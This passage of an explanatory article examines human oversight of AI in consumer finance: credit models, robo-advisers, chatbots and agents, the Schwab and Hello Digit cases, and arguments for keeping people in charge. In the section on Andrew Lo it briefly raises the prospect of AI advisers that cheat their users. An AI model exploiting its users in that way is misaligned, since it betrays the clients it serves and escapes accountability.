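# Human oversight of consumer-facing AI in finance

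## Consumer-facing AI in finance and the people around it

Banks, lenders, insurers and advice firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who may borrow, choose investments, answer customers' questions and, more recently, carry out transactions for them. Human oversight is any arrangement by which people set, watch, correct or stop what such a system does. Those people may work for the firm that runs the system, one of its suppliers or a regulator, and sometimes the consumer has to do the checking. Firms and regulators often cite human oversight as assurance that somebody remains in charge. The claim that a person's involvement makes customers more willing to trust a service needs separate evidence from the claim that it makes the service better.

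### Four kinds of system

A credit-scoring model uses facts about a loan applicant, such as past repayments, existing debts and income, to produce a number that ranks the applicant by risk. The number is often a probability of default, *p*, which is the estimated chance that the borrower will stop paying within a set period, such as a year. The lender sets a cut-off *c* and lends where *p* is below *c*. Older models are little more than points tables. Newer ones use machine learning, in which software estimates from records of past loans how these facts relate to whether borrowers repay.

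A consumer-harming error is an output that leaves a consumer worse off than a correct one would. The obvious example is a wrongful refusal. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance*, a review of the market by an American consumer organisation, lists denied credit first among the consequences. But refusing someone who would have repaid is not always a model error. Of 100 applicants whose chance of default is 7%, about 93 will repay, and a lender with a cut-off of 5% refuses all 100 even if the model is correct. The model errs when *p*, its estimate of the chance of default, is wrong, either because the facts were wrong or because the model weighed them badly. An error in the applicant's favour can also do harm, by clearing a loan that the borrower cannot afford.

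A robo-adviser uses a questionnaire to choose an investment portfolio. The customer enters their age, income and goal, when they need the money, and roughly how large a loss they could bear. An algorithm uses the answers to assign the customer a risk category and a matching mix of funds, which it rebalances as prices move. Some services add a human adviser who can discuss or change the result. The typical harmful error is unsuitable advice. For example, a customer who needs a house deposit in two years might tick "growth" without fully understanding it, end up holding mostly shares, and sell them after prices fall. The algorithm may have run exactly as designed, in which case the fault lies in questions missing from the questionnaire.

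A chatbot answers questions in text, sometimes using documents such as bank statements that the user supplies. Most current chatbots rest on large language models, which build an answer by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next, so fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. A bank's own chatbot works inside a regulated firm, but general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini largely sit outside the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not. Nobody built or authorised these general-purpose tools as financial advisers, yet *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) estimated that some 9 million UK adults already put financial questions to them. Sheldon Mills led this review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. The tools'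 typical error is giving false information. Debt advisers told Mills that they had to steer people back to a safer course after a general-purpose tool gave them a wrong answer.

An AI agent can also act on a consumer's behalf. With a goal, a set of permissions and access to accounts or other software, it can make a payment, complete an application or switch a savings account. Mills cites two American investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, that let customers connect their own agents and have them trade on criteria the customer has set. Robinhood also lets such agents spend on a credit card. An agent may make the same mistake as a chatbot, such as misreading the withdrawal terms of a savings account, but the consumer may discover it only after the money has moved.

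### One loan application

Many people shape each of these systems before a consumer encounters it. To see who they are, suppose a hospital porter applies online to a UK bank for a £6,000 loan.

The first people to affect the result work at a credit bureau, a company she has never dealt with, which gathers repayment records from lenders and supplies them to other lenders. The bureau sends the bank her file, which includes a missed payment by someone with a similar name who once lived at her address. The bank's model uses the file to estimate a 7% probability that she will default, when the estimate would have been 3% without the error.

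The model's builders may work at the bank or at an outside vendor. They choose which facts the model uses, which past loans it learns from and what counts as a default. Consumer Reports describes a supply chain in which different firms may collect and clean the data, train the model and package it into a product. As a result, the people who know a model's weaknesses may never speak to the people who rely on it.

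A manager in the credit department has already decided what happens at 7%. Under her policy, the bank lends automatically below 4%, refuses automatically above 8%, and sends everything in between to a loan officer. She will never see the porter's application, but her thresholds determine whether a loan officer does.

The loan officer is the reviewer, the person who checks individual outputs. He sees the score, the bureau file and perhaps a short list of the factors that weighed most. He can override the model's recommendation, rightly or wrongly. Whether he catches the mistake may depend on small things, such as whether his screen shows the name and address behind the missed payment and whether he has ten minutes to ring the applicant.

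Compliance staff check that the bank's lending follows the rules on affordability and discrimination, but they will review this case only if it is in their sample. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole area. The regulator authorises the bank and supervises its conduct but makes no lending decisions. The porter has the least power over the outcome, yet she is the only one in the chain who knows that the missed payment is not hers.

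The loan officer is a human in the loop because the bank neither lends nor refuses until he decides. The system acts by itself outside the middle band. If an operations team watches those automatic decisions as they happen and can hold a payout or reopen a refusal, its members are humans on the loop. The credit manager, the compliance staff and the senior manager oversee the system as a whole. They work on the model, the cut-offs and the pattern of results, and they can change the policy or withdraw the model.

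These arrangements catch different errors. Only somebody who opens the porter's file can find the stray payment in it. But if the model also overstates the risk of everyone who has recently moved to the country by two percentage points, a loan officer reviewing forty of their applications will see forty plausible scores. That error shows up when someone compares predicted with actual defaults over thousands of loans. Many firms may not be checking for such errors. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, about two-thirds of the responding firms were not monitoring their AI for bias or arbitrary discrimination. Some of those firms do not lend, so the figure is at best a rough guide to lenders.

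A new use of AI in such a process does not always reduce human control. Mills separates automation from autonomy, using loan assessment as his example. If a bank already assessed applications automatically, replacing the older method with AI does not change the staff's position in the process. Oversight depends on that position, and Mills provides a scale for it.

### Five roles for the human

The five roles on the scale are, in order, operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They follow a scheme that Feng, McDonald and Zhang devised for AI agents in general in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same five levels, traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. The five-role scale has no regulatory force. The FCA's web page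 introducing the review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), presents the review's recommendations as matters for the FCA's board to consider.

The examples in the table are from Mills. The last column follows Feng and colleagues for the first three roles and Mills for the other two.

| Human role | Example | What the human can still correct |
|---|---|---|
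| Operator | A financial adviser asks an AI tool to summarise the notes on a client's circumstances | Everything: the adviser runs the work and can discard the summary |
| Collaborator | A customer and a chatbot build a budget together, step by step | Any step as it happens, by editing the plan or taking over the task |
| Consultant | AI compares products across the market and recommends one; an adviser directs the work and signs it off | The aims and preferences; the human can pause the work and ask for changes |
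| Approver | An agent switches a customer's savings to another account; the customer authorises each step | The proposed action, by refusing it before it takes effect |
| Observer | An agent moves balances and pays bills across several providers; the customer monitors | The limits for future actions; past ones need undoing |

The consultant role is ambiguous because Mills describes it in two ways. In one, the AI recommends and the human decides; in the other, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues had in mind, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. Under the first description, an adviser who thinks a recommended pension is wrong for her client can reject it, and her decision is final. Under the second, she can tell the system that the client dislikes risk and ask for a new plan, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that she may be unable to take over the task or freely edit the result.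 Describing a firm's staff as consultants therefore doesn't establish whether any of them can override the system.

Something similar happens with approvers. In Mills's savings example, the customer authorises each step and so is clearly in the loop. But in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, the agent turns to the user only in specified risk scenarios. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, describes an agent that does so only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone. In both cases the user approves a few actions and at most watches the rest, and under ARC whoever wrote the list of risk scenarios has more say than the approver. Even a customer who authorises every step sees only the transfer the agent proposes, and may never learn of a better account that it passed over.

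An observer is on the loop. She can narrow the agent's limits or stop it, but if it has already paid the wrong company, she has to notice the payment in a log and then get a refund. According to Mills, this is where the harder problems of consent, accountability and redress (correction or compensation for a harmed consumer) arise.

The scheme also leaves out people who are affected by an agent but don't use it. Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever asks for the agent's services, which is the bank when it scores a loan application. The loan officer can then have a strong role while the porter applying for the loan has none, so a statement that humans remain in control may be true only of the officer. With a savings agent, the customer is both the user and the person who stands to lose.

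Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability, so better technology does not by itself change anyone's place on the scale. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action still has little autonomy. Mills expects firms to vary the role with the stakes, giving AI more freedom in routine, easily reversed work and keeping tighter control over actions that are high-value or matter a good deal to the customer.

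### How far firms have gone

Mills cites a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached advanced stages. The centre surveyed 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the 203 fintechs (technology-led financial companies), 47% were at advanced stages, compared with 30% of the 149 traditional institutions. Firms took part voluntarily and rated their own progress. The centre warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond, and that smaller institutions make up a relatively high share of the sample. The 81% is therefore not an estimate of AI adoption among UK banks, though readers of the Mills Review could easily take it for one.

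Four of the five most common uses of AI were internal, with process automation first at 79%. Among the uses closer to consumers, 74% of firms had AI-powered customer support at the pilot stage or beyond, and 54% had credit risk modelling. Although agents are a recent technology, 52% of firms were adopting them in some form, 29% as pilots and 23% at more mature stages.

Mills adds that most deployment of agents "remains limited in scope and subject to human oversight". This claim has weaker support than the adoption figures. His footnote points to a Bank of England and FCA survey from November 2024, and he says himself that agents were effectively absent from surveys of that period. He may still be right, since he also drew on meetings with firms and 140 written submissions, which described higher-risk, customer-facing uses of AI as still relatively limited. But the Cambridge figures on agents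 measure how mature a firm's adoption is, and don't show how many agents need a person's approval before they act. Of those firms, 55% named the loss of human oversight among the main risks of AI in finance.

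## What designers and programmers decide

Before a loan officer opens a file or a customer watches an agent pay her bills, product managers, data scientists, programmers and the staff who write the firm's lending or investment policy have decided what the system will calculate and what will follow from the result. Those decisions are also a form of human oversight, and each one affects every customer the system deals with. Mills expects this kind of control to become more important because, as systems act more on their own, people's work moves from carrying out tasks to setting the conditions for them.

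### What to predict, and from which data

A lender wants to know whether a loan is a good idea. Records of past loans don't show this, so the designers choose a recorded outcome to predict instead, usually default, and define it. Suppose they count a loan as a default if the borrower falls three payments behind within a year. A borrower who kept up her payments by skipping meals then counts as a success, and so does one who stopped paying in the fourteenth month. A team that wanted to predict whether loans were affordable would need other records, such as whether borrowers took on new debt to meet the repayments.

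The records have gaps as well. A lender can see whether people repay only if it lent to them. If its staff used to refuse most self-employed applicants, the model has few self-employed borrowers to learn from, and those few were probably stronger applicants than the ones refused. The designers can buy data from other lenders, make a few loans to people they would normally refuse, or accept the gap. They also choose which facts about an applicant the model may use. A postcode might improve the predictions but also correlate with ethnicity, so somebody has to decide whether to leave it out.

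Training does not correct for badly chosen data. Consumer Reports notes that neural networks, which combine very large numbers of weighted signals, are trained to treat a prediction as correct when it matches the data, so unreliable data can produce a model that is both poor and overconfident. If the hospital porter's bureau file includes a stranger's missed payment, a model trained on that file learns from the payment as if it were hers.

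### What counts as success

Designers need a measure to compare versions of a system. Simple accuracy is a poor measure for credit. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 95% of the time but useless. Teams therefore often measure ranking, for example how often the model gives a borrower who defaulted a higher risk than one who repaid. But a model can rank borrowers well and still get the level of risk wrong. Doubling every risk estimate would not change the ranking, but it would make a lender with a fixed cut-off refuse many more people.

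The measure matters just as much for a chatbot. If a bank judges its chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a call to staff, a customer who gives up in frustration improves the score. Consumer Reports expects that systems optimised for engagement will tell users what they want to hear, and that systems optimised for automation will lead to overconfident advice or too little human review. It adds that companies' internal targets often reward using AI or cutting costs over getting better results for consumers. Consumer Reports bases this argument on incentives and does not estimate how often the harms occur. The argument is still a reason to ask a firm what its design team was trying to increase.

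### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose that a lender gains 100 when a borrower repays a loan and loses 900 when a borrower defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected profit on the loan is

100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* = 100 − 1,000*p*

This is above zero when *p* is below 100/1,000, so a lender that counts only its own money lends below 10%.

A default also hurts the borrower, who may face collection charges and years of dearer credit. Suppose the lender puts that harm at 600 and gives it the same weight as its own losses. The expected value of the loan becomes

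100(1 − *p*) − (900 + 600)*p* = 100 − 1,600*p*

and the limit falls to 100/1,600, or 6.25%.

A loan to an applicant with an 8% chance of default is worth 20 to the lender on the first calculation and −28 on the second, so the lender would accept her under one policy and refuse her under the other, using the same model, data and estimate. The error in the porter's file, which raised her estimate from 3% to 7%, would lose her the loan only under the stricter policy.

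A stricter limit can hurt borrowers who would have repaid. Of 100 applicants with an 8% risk of default, about 92 would repay, and some of them may need the money for a car to get to work. A lender that counts the harm of a default should also count the benefit of a repaid loan. If that benefit is *b*, the limit becomes (100 + *b*)/(1,600 + *b*). When *b* is 100, the limit is about 11.8%, higher than the limit based on profit alone. People have to choose *b* and the 600 because neither can be worked out from repayment records, and a lender that leaves both out has in effect set them at zero.

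A reviewer of individual cases never sees this choice. The loan officer's screen shows a risk estimate, a file and perhaps a recommendation. He can ask whether 8% is right for this applicant, and he may discover that the credit bureau has confused the applicant with someone else. But the credit department decided whether 8% is an acceptable risk before the application arrived. An approval at 8% looks the same to him whether his managers ignored the harm to borrowers or weighed it against the benefits. If he disagrees and starts refusing everyone above 6.25%, he is changing the bank's policy on his own, while his colleagues go on approving the same kind of applicant.

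### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

A robo-adviser depends on a longer series of such choices. *Robo-Advising* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021), a research review by an economist and a researcher at the asset manager Amundi, divides the process into three steps. The firm profiles the customer, defines which investments it is prepared to recommend, and works out a portfolio from them.

Most firms base the profile on how much risk customers say they are willing to take, often rated from 1 to 10. These ratings are hard to compare, since one person's 6 may be another's 4. Some firms also use customers' income, debts and assets to estimate how large a loss they could afford. European rules require firms to ask about financial knowledge, and robo-advisers lower the risk rating of customers who have little. Some firms let customers name a goal, such as saving for a house deposit, but don't necessarily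 use it in the calculation. Few take account of savings held elsewhere.

The usual method for the last step goes back to work by the economist Harry Markowitz in 1952, which weighs the expected return of a portfolio against its variance, a measure of how widely returns swing. In the simplest version the customer holds only shares and cash, and the proportion to put in shares is

*m* / (*a* × *v*)

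Here *m* is the return the firm expects from shares above the return on cash, *v* is the variance of share returns, and *a* is a number the firm derives from the questionnaire to represent the customer's dislike of risk. Suppose *m* is 0.04, or 4% a year, and *v* is also 0.04, which means that returns typically fall within 20 percentage points of their average. A customer whose *a* is 2 gets 50% in shares, and a more cautious customer whose *a* is 4 gets 25%. If the designers raise *m* to 6%, the first customer's holding rises to 75%, even though her answers have not changed.

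Customers can seldom check these assumptions. Bianchi and Brière find that robo-advisers rarely disclose how they choose investments or estimate variances, and even more rarely disclose their expected returns. Bianchi and Brière also cite a study by Beketov, Lehmann and Wittke of 219 robo-advisers in 28 countries. About 40% used Markowitz's method or a variant of it, another 27% matched customers to sample portfolios on a predefined grid, and 14% used constant weights.

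Firms turn similar profiles into very different portfolios. Bianchi and Brière's review cites a 2019 comparison of 53 American and German robo-advisers by Boreiko and Massarotti. Portfolios for a "moderate" investor held 56% in shares on average, but the figure ranged from 14% to 100%, and for a "conservative" investor it ranged from zero to 100%. Some of this variation may come from honest differences in forecasts, or in what each firm means by "moderate". But the main driver was the firm's expertise in a type of asset, which Boreiko and Massarotti measured by how much of its fund list that type made up. A customer's holding in shares thus depended heavily on which funds the firm offered. Human advisers are not obviously more consistent. In a Canadian study that the review also cites, differences between advisers explained more of the variation in clients' exposure to risk than the clients'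 own characteristics did.

Little of this needs AI in the modern sense, and Bianchi and Brière consider three possible reasons why firms had added so little. First, finance theory may not yet show how to build AI into portfolio models, though some researchers argue that AI already produces better estimates of risk and return. Second, regulation may hold firms back. An American robo-adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to serve their interests, and must use properly tested algorithms and disclose their limitations. Third, more AI might make the service worse for customers, because the firm would find it harder to explain why it recommended a portfolio. Bianchi and Brière give this last reason considerable weight, since complex financial products have done the most damage to people who understand them least. Their review predates the spread of chatbots, and they acknowledge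 that precise information on firms' use of AI was often missing even then.

### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

Even a simple algorithm can carry out a choice that costs customers money. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser run by the American broker Charles Schwab, charged no advisory fee and held part of its customers' portfolios in cash. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid customers.

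In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers in the United States, charged three Schwab subsidiaries over what they had told customers about the cash in their robo-adviser portfolios. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) covers disclosures made between March 2015 and November 2018, in which Schwab attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave customers with less money for the same risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's director of enforcement, said the amount was really based on "how much money the company wanted to make".

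The subsidiaries agreed to pay harmed clients $187 million, consisting of a $135 million civil penalty and about $52 million in disgorgement (the surrender of gains) and interest. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. Charles Schwab defended the product, saying that it let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some cash, and that cash was a key part of any sound investment strategy.

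That defence has some merit. Cash does steady a portfolio, and an investor might reasonably prefer this arrangement to a fee, but she needs to know what it costs her. Suppose a portfolio holds 10% in cash, and the cash earns 4 percentage points a year less than the investments it replaces. The investor gives up 0.4% of her portfolio each year, which is within the 0.25% to 0.50% that Bianchi and Brière give as the typical fee for a fully automated American service. The SEC objected to how Schwab described the cash, and did not claim that robo-advisers are barred from holding it.

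People controlled this system throughout, and according to the SEC, their control caused the harm. An adviser who checked one customer's portfolio against the firm's model would have found that the cash allocation matched. To see the problem, she would have needed the internal analysis of returns or some knowledge of how the affiliated bank made its money. Lam, an outsider, worked out part of the problem in 2016, six years before the settlement. Bianchi and Brière cite Lam's argument that the unusually large cash holding let Schwab profit from the difference in interest rates.

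### Hello Digit's automatic savings

Hello Digit, a San Francisco company, sold an app that saved money for people who found it hard to save. Customers gave the app access to their checking (current) accounts and paid $5 a month. An algorithm analysed each account, determined when and how much to save, and moved the money to an account in Hello Digit's name, held for the customers' benefit. The company advertised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee". The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the transfers routinely overdrew customers' accounts, and that their banks charged them fees for this. According to the CFPB, Hello Digit received complaints about the overdrafts every day.

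The algorithm is proprietary, but any tool of this kind needs a safety margin. Suppose a customer has $400 and the algorithm predicts $300 of bills before payday. It moves $60 into savings, and after she pays the bills, an unexpected $50 repair leaves her $10 overdrawn. If the designers had set the algorithm always to leave $100 beyond the predicted bills, it would have moved nothing that week. A wider margin means fewer overdrafts but less saving, so the right width depends on how bad an overdraft is compared with a missed chance to save, much as the lender's cut-off depends on the cost of a default. At the 1% annual bonus that Hello Digit advertised in 2017, $60 would earn 60 cents in a year. A single overdraft fee of, say, $30 would equal fifty years of that bonus, though for many customers the habit of saving was presumably worth more than the bonus.

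The trade publication Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022) reports Digit's own estimate that its service caused overdrafts for 1% to 2% of users. Digit had promised that the app would not cause overdrafts and had sold it to people who were already short of money, so an error rate that a designer might accept in film recommendations was harder to justify here.

Managers then made the harm worse with a refund rule. NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action*, a commentary by an American credit union association that quotes the order at length, describes an internal policy of reimbursing each user for no more than two overdrafts. The company also refused refunds to people who had taken the obvious step of disconnecting their bank account or cancelling their subscription to protect themselves after an overdraft. The bureau also found that the company had kept a significant part of the interest on customers'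 savings after promising in 2017 not to.

On 10 August 2022 the bureau ordered Hello Digit to pay a $2.7 million penalty and to reimburse the overdraft charges it had wrongly declined to cover. The CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* sets this redress at a minimum of $68,145, which would cover about 2,300 charges at $30 each. The company had received nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement since 2017, so the refusals covered by the order were probably a small fraction of the requests. The number of requests is not a count of people harmed, since one customer could make several.

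Hello Digit's customers were observers in Mills's sense, able to see a transfer in their account and complain about it afterwards. The company had marketed the app as a way to save "without thinking about it", so it had little reason to expect them to watch closely. Its staff were better placed to notice problems because they received complaints daily, and they could widen the margin or drop the guarantee. As with Schwab, the regulator based its case on false statements to customers. The case did not set a standard for how cautious a savings algorithm must be.

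### What a chatbot must refuse, and when it hands over

Designers have less direct control over a chatbot. Older customer-service bots followed scripts, so somebody at the bank had approved every sentence a customer could receive. As Mills observes, newer ones can interpret much more varied language, and nobody can write out all their replies beforehand. Designers instead set limits by choosing which documents the chatbot may draw on, which subjects it must decline (such as whether to transfer a particular pension), and which signs should bring in a member of staff.

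Mills expects firms to keep people involved in complex complaints, disputed transactions and cases of possible fraud or financial loss. Designers and programmers have to turn those categories into rules that software can apply, but customers don't say which category their message belongs to. "I don't recognise this payment" clearly concerns a disputed transaction, while "Why is my balance £200 lower than yesterday?" reads like a routine query even though it may concern the same theft.

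Suppose that passing a conversation to a person costs the bank £5, and that catching a fraud this way saves £500 on average. The bank should pass on any conversation where the chance of fraud is above 5/500, or 1%. If the customer bears £450 of the loss and the bank counts only its own £50, the threshold rises to 10%, and many more victims stay with the chatbot. A fraud specialist will not learn about these victims by reviewing the conversations that are passed to her.

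Designers need to take the same care in deciding which questions a chatbot should refuse. A chatbot that discusses pension transfers too freely may give unsuitable advice, but if it refuses every question about pensions, customers may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that the bank does not control.

### When the model comes from outside

Many firms buy or rent a model instead of building one, but they still make many of the decisions described above. A lender using a vendor's credit score chooses between cut-offs of 10% and 6.25%. A bank that rents a language model decides what its chatbot is for, which documents and accounts it can reach, and when staff take over. The bank can also decide not to use the model.

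A bank usually cannot decide what data the provider used to build the model, how it defined a correct answer, or what behaviour it rewarded in training. The bank can tell its chatbot to answer only from the bank's own documents, but it can't remove what the model has already learned from other sources. The provider may not have full control either. Consumer Reports describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a system that routes work among several models, which adds more parties to the supply chain. It also cites a *Guardian* report that a later version, GPT-5.2, had used an AI-generated encyclopedia as a source.

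The buyer may not choose when the model changes, either. Suppose a vendor's new version raises the same applicants' risk estimates by one percentage point on average. An applicant who scored 9.5% last month might now score 10.5%, and a lender with a 10% cut-off would refuse her even though nobody there had changed the policy. The lender would have to notice the shift, work out which version was more accurate, and perhaps move the cut-off. Language models change often. Consumer Reports says updates to the main chatbots come months apart, and Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models, the most capable of their time, between late 2025 and July 2026. After an update, instructions that reliably stopped the old version from recommending particular funds may need testing again.

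A firm can regain some of this control by contract, for example through advance notice of changes, the right to stay on an old version for a time, or access to the provider's test results. How much it regains depends on its bargaining power. Mills thinks large established firms may be able to use theirs with AI suppliers, and warns that dependence on a few providers could affect whether smaller firms get advanced models on fair terms. He also names lock-in as a risk. A bank that has spent two years fitting its instructions, tests and software to one provider's model would have to redo much of that work to switch to another.

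An applicant misjudged by one lender's model may get a fair estimate from a lender with a different model, but if all the lenders buy the same score, she may meet the same mistake at each of them. No single buyer can solve this problem. Mills warns of such common points of failure across the financial system. Only the provider can correct a bought-in model, whoever is legally answerable for its errors. A lender that loses confidence in the model can switch it off if it has kept another way of assessing applications and staff who know how to use it.

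## Why humans should stay in charge, and the objections

Keeping staff who can assess a loan without the model costs money, so a lender has to know what it wants them for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons lawmakers might want a person involved in an automated decision, including correcting mistakes, bearing responsibility, protecting the dignity of those affected, slowing the process down and preserving a job. The three law professors complain that policymakers rarely specify which reason they mean. The reason affects whom a firm should appoint. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, point out that a firm needs someone who knows the subject to check accuracy, but someone who knows the rules to meet a legal duty.

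Four arguments for human oversight matter most in consumer finance. Those about error correction and personal circumstances are based on the claim that human involvement improves decisions. The other two, about accountability and respect, could succeed even if human involvement left decisions no more accurate, or made them slightly less accurate.

### Correcting errors

The argument from error correction has three premises and a conclusion:

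1. A model works only from the data and categories its designers gave it.
2. Sometimes the data are wrong, or a case is unlike those the model learned from.
3. A person who examines the case can notice this and put the result right.
4. So a person should check the model's results before they take effect.

The stranger's missed payment in the hospital porter's file is a case of this kind. Crootof and colleagues describe a real one from Michigan, where the state unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, accused people of fraud if they did not reply, and took money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93%, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the accusation. Human review may not explain the whole difference, because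 the reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, and reviewers still let through many false accusations.

The weak point is the claim that the person will put the result right, because a reviewer can also spoil a correct one. Suppose a model gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. A reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct results. Review reduces the number of errors only if

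*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If a model gets 80 of 1,000 borderline loan applications wrong, a loan officer who catches half of the errors fixes 40. But if he also overturns 5% of the 920 correct results, he adds 46 errors, and the lender ends up with 86 mistakes instead of 80. At these rates, he reduces errors only if the model gets more than one case in eleven wrong. The legal scholar Orly Lobel, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, has argued that the law should sometimes forbid people to enter the loop when they would introduce error and bias.

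But the officer doesn't have to be better than the model at predicting default. He may well do worse if he re-estimates the risk from the same file, but ringing the porter to ask about the missed payment gives him information that wasn't in the model's data. The argument therefore supports a reviewer who has access to other information and the time to use it, but gives little support to one who only rechecks the model's inputs.

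### Bearing the consequences

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks AI advisers lack an enforceable fiduciary duty, though MIT News quotes him as saying that AI clearly has the financial expertise. *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026) explains that a human adviser who breaches that duty may face regulatory penalties, a civil claim and in some cases prosecution. An AI system faces none of these, so the principle of putting the client first "has no teeth". Lo also said, in a talk reported by Vereckey in *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?*, that chatbots that cheat their users "will not go to prison".

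His reasoning comes to this:

1. An adviser can profit at a client's expense, often without the client noticing.
2. A duty to put the client first has force only if whoever breaks it suffers for it.
3. An AI system cannot pay a fine, lose a licence or go to prison.
4. So somebody who can suffer consequences must stand behind the advice.

Lo concludes that humans can leave the relationship completely only once somebody has solved the problem of fiduciary duty for AI.

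But "somebody" could be a company. American robo-advisers already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and Schwab's subsidiaries paid $187 million over portfolios that an algorithm had assembled. A human adviser does not guarantee the protection Lo describes either. IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice* notes that legal obligations differ among registered investment advisers, stockbrokers and insurance agents, and that some owe no fiduciary duty. Lo's premises therefore do not show that a person must take part in each conversation.

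A person or company must answer for the system, and for general-purpose chatbots it is unclear who that is. Sebastian Benthall, a New York University researcher quoted in IBTimes UK, calls the question of who is responsible "really unresolved". A company's liability also has to affect the people who can change what the system does. If a penalty costs only the shareholders, the manager who chose the cash allocation has less reason to choose differently next time.

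Lo is trying to narrow the gap. His group plans to train a model on American laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics, so that it learns how advisers have exploited clients and avoids doing the same. If this works, an AI adviser might be more loyal than many human ones, and the threat of punishment would matter less. But a loyal adviser can still make honest mistakes, and a client who loses £20,000 because of one needs somebody other than the model to compensate her, since the model has no money.

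### Judging circumstances

A model can have an accurate file and make an estimate that is right for people with similar files, yet the decision can still be wrong for a particular applicant. For example, a widower who missed two payments in the month his wife died, and has paid on time ever since, may have the same record as someone who is running out of money. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) gives a recent job change and temporary hardship as reasons for a loan officer to depart from a model's recommendation.

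1. A lending rule treats people alike if their recorded facts are alike.
2. People with the same recorded facts can differ in ways that matter to the decision.
3. Only someone who is free to look beyond the record can take those differences into account.
4. So a lender should leave some decisions to a person with discretion.

The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a German research institute, interviewed people involved in lending to find out how this works in practice. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes a traffic-light system much like the three bands at the porter's bank. Green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the scores, help the customer avoid mistakes on the form and pass the case on, but they cannot decide the outcome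 when the signal is green or red.

One adviser, René Stephan, told the researchers about parents on parental leave. He would never have thought the bank could offer them a mortgage, but a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. The parents got this chance because Stephan happened to ask. Another adviser might have accepted the system's answer, and a red signal would not by itself have sent the case to an analyst. Interviews like these can show that staff use discretion, but not whether the borrowers they approve repay their loans.

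The system's designers could reply that the flaw in this example is fixable. HIIG notes that most of these systems still run on rigid if-then rules and make little use of adaptive AI. A bank that mishandles parental leave could add a question about it to the form, and probably should. This works for common circumstances, but less well for a bereavement followed by a delayed inheritance, or for the many other combinations that are each too rare for anyone to write a rule or for a model to learn a pattern.

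Prejudice is a more serious problem. Analysts who are free to excuse the widower are also free to mark down a single mother, and HIIG found that prejudices against particular ways of life can affect assessments. Crootof and colleagues add that a system that tailors decisions to individuals by default loses the fairness of treating like cases alike. The case for human discretion can still hold if that discretion is narrow. Analysts might be allowed to depart from the rule only when an applicant supplies a relevant fact missing from the record, and be required to write that fact down. A manager could then check whether men and women with similar facts got similar answers.

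### A hearing for the person refused

1. A refusal of credit can cost someone a home, or a job that she needs a car to reach.
2. Whoever makes such a decision about a person owes her a chance to answer it.
3. Her answer counts for something only if the listener understands it and can change the decision.
4. So the lender owes her a hearing before a person with the power to reverse the refusal.

An essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, similarly argues that courts and public agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand from the inside what it is to lose benefits or go to prison. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, a Supreme Court case, for the principle that the person who hears a case must also decide it. HIIG's front-desk staff would fail that test when the signal is red, because they can listen sympathetically to a customer but cannot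 change the answer.

The argument from respect concludes that a person should hear the applicant, but its premises require only a listener. Current chatbots can read a letter about a bereavement and respond to its details. If a lender let one reverse refusals, it is not obvious what the applicant would lack. One answer, close to Jotwell's, is that being heard requires a listener who could be in the same position and who knows what a refusal feels like. This will not convince readers who care only that someone or something considered the applicant's reasons properly. For them, the case for a human listener depends on whether software considers such reasons well, and the argument from respect becomes part of the argument from error correction.

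### Green's critique

All four arguments assume, to some degree, that the person can do the job. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents, the latest from 2021. He uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

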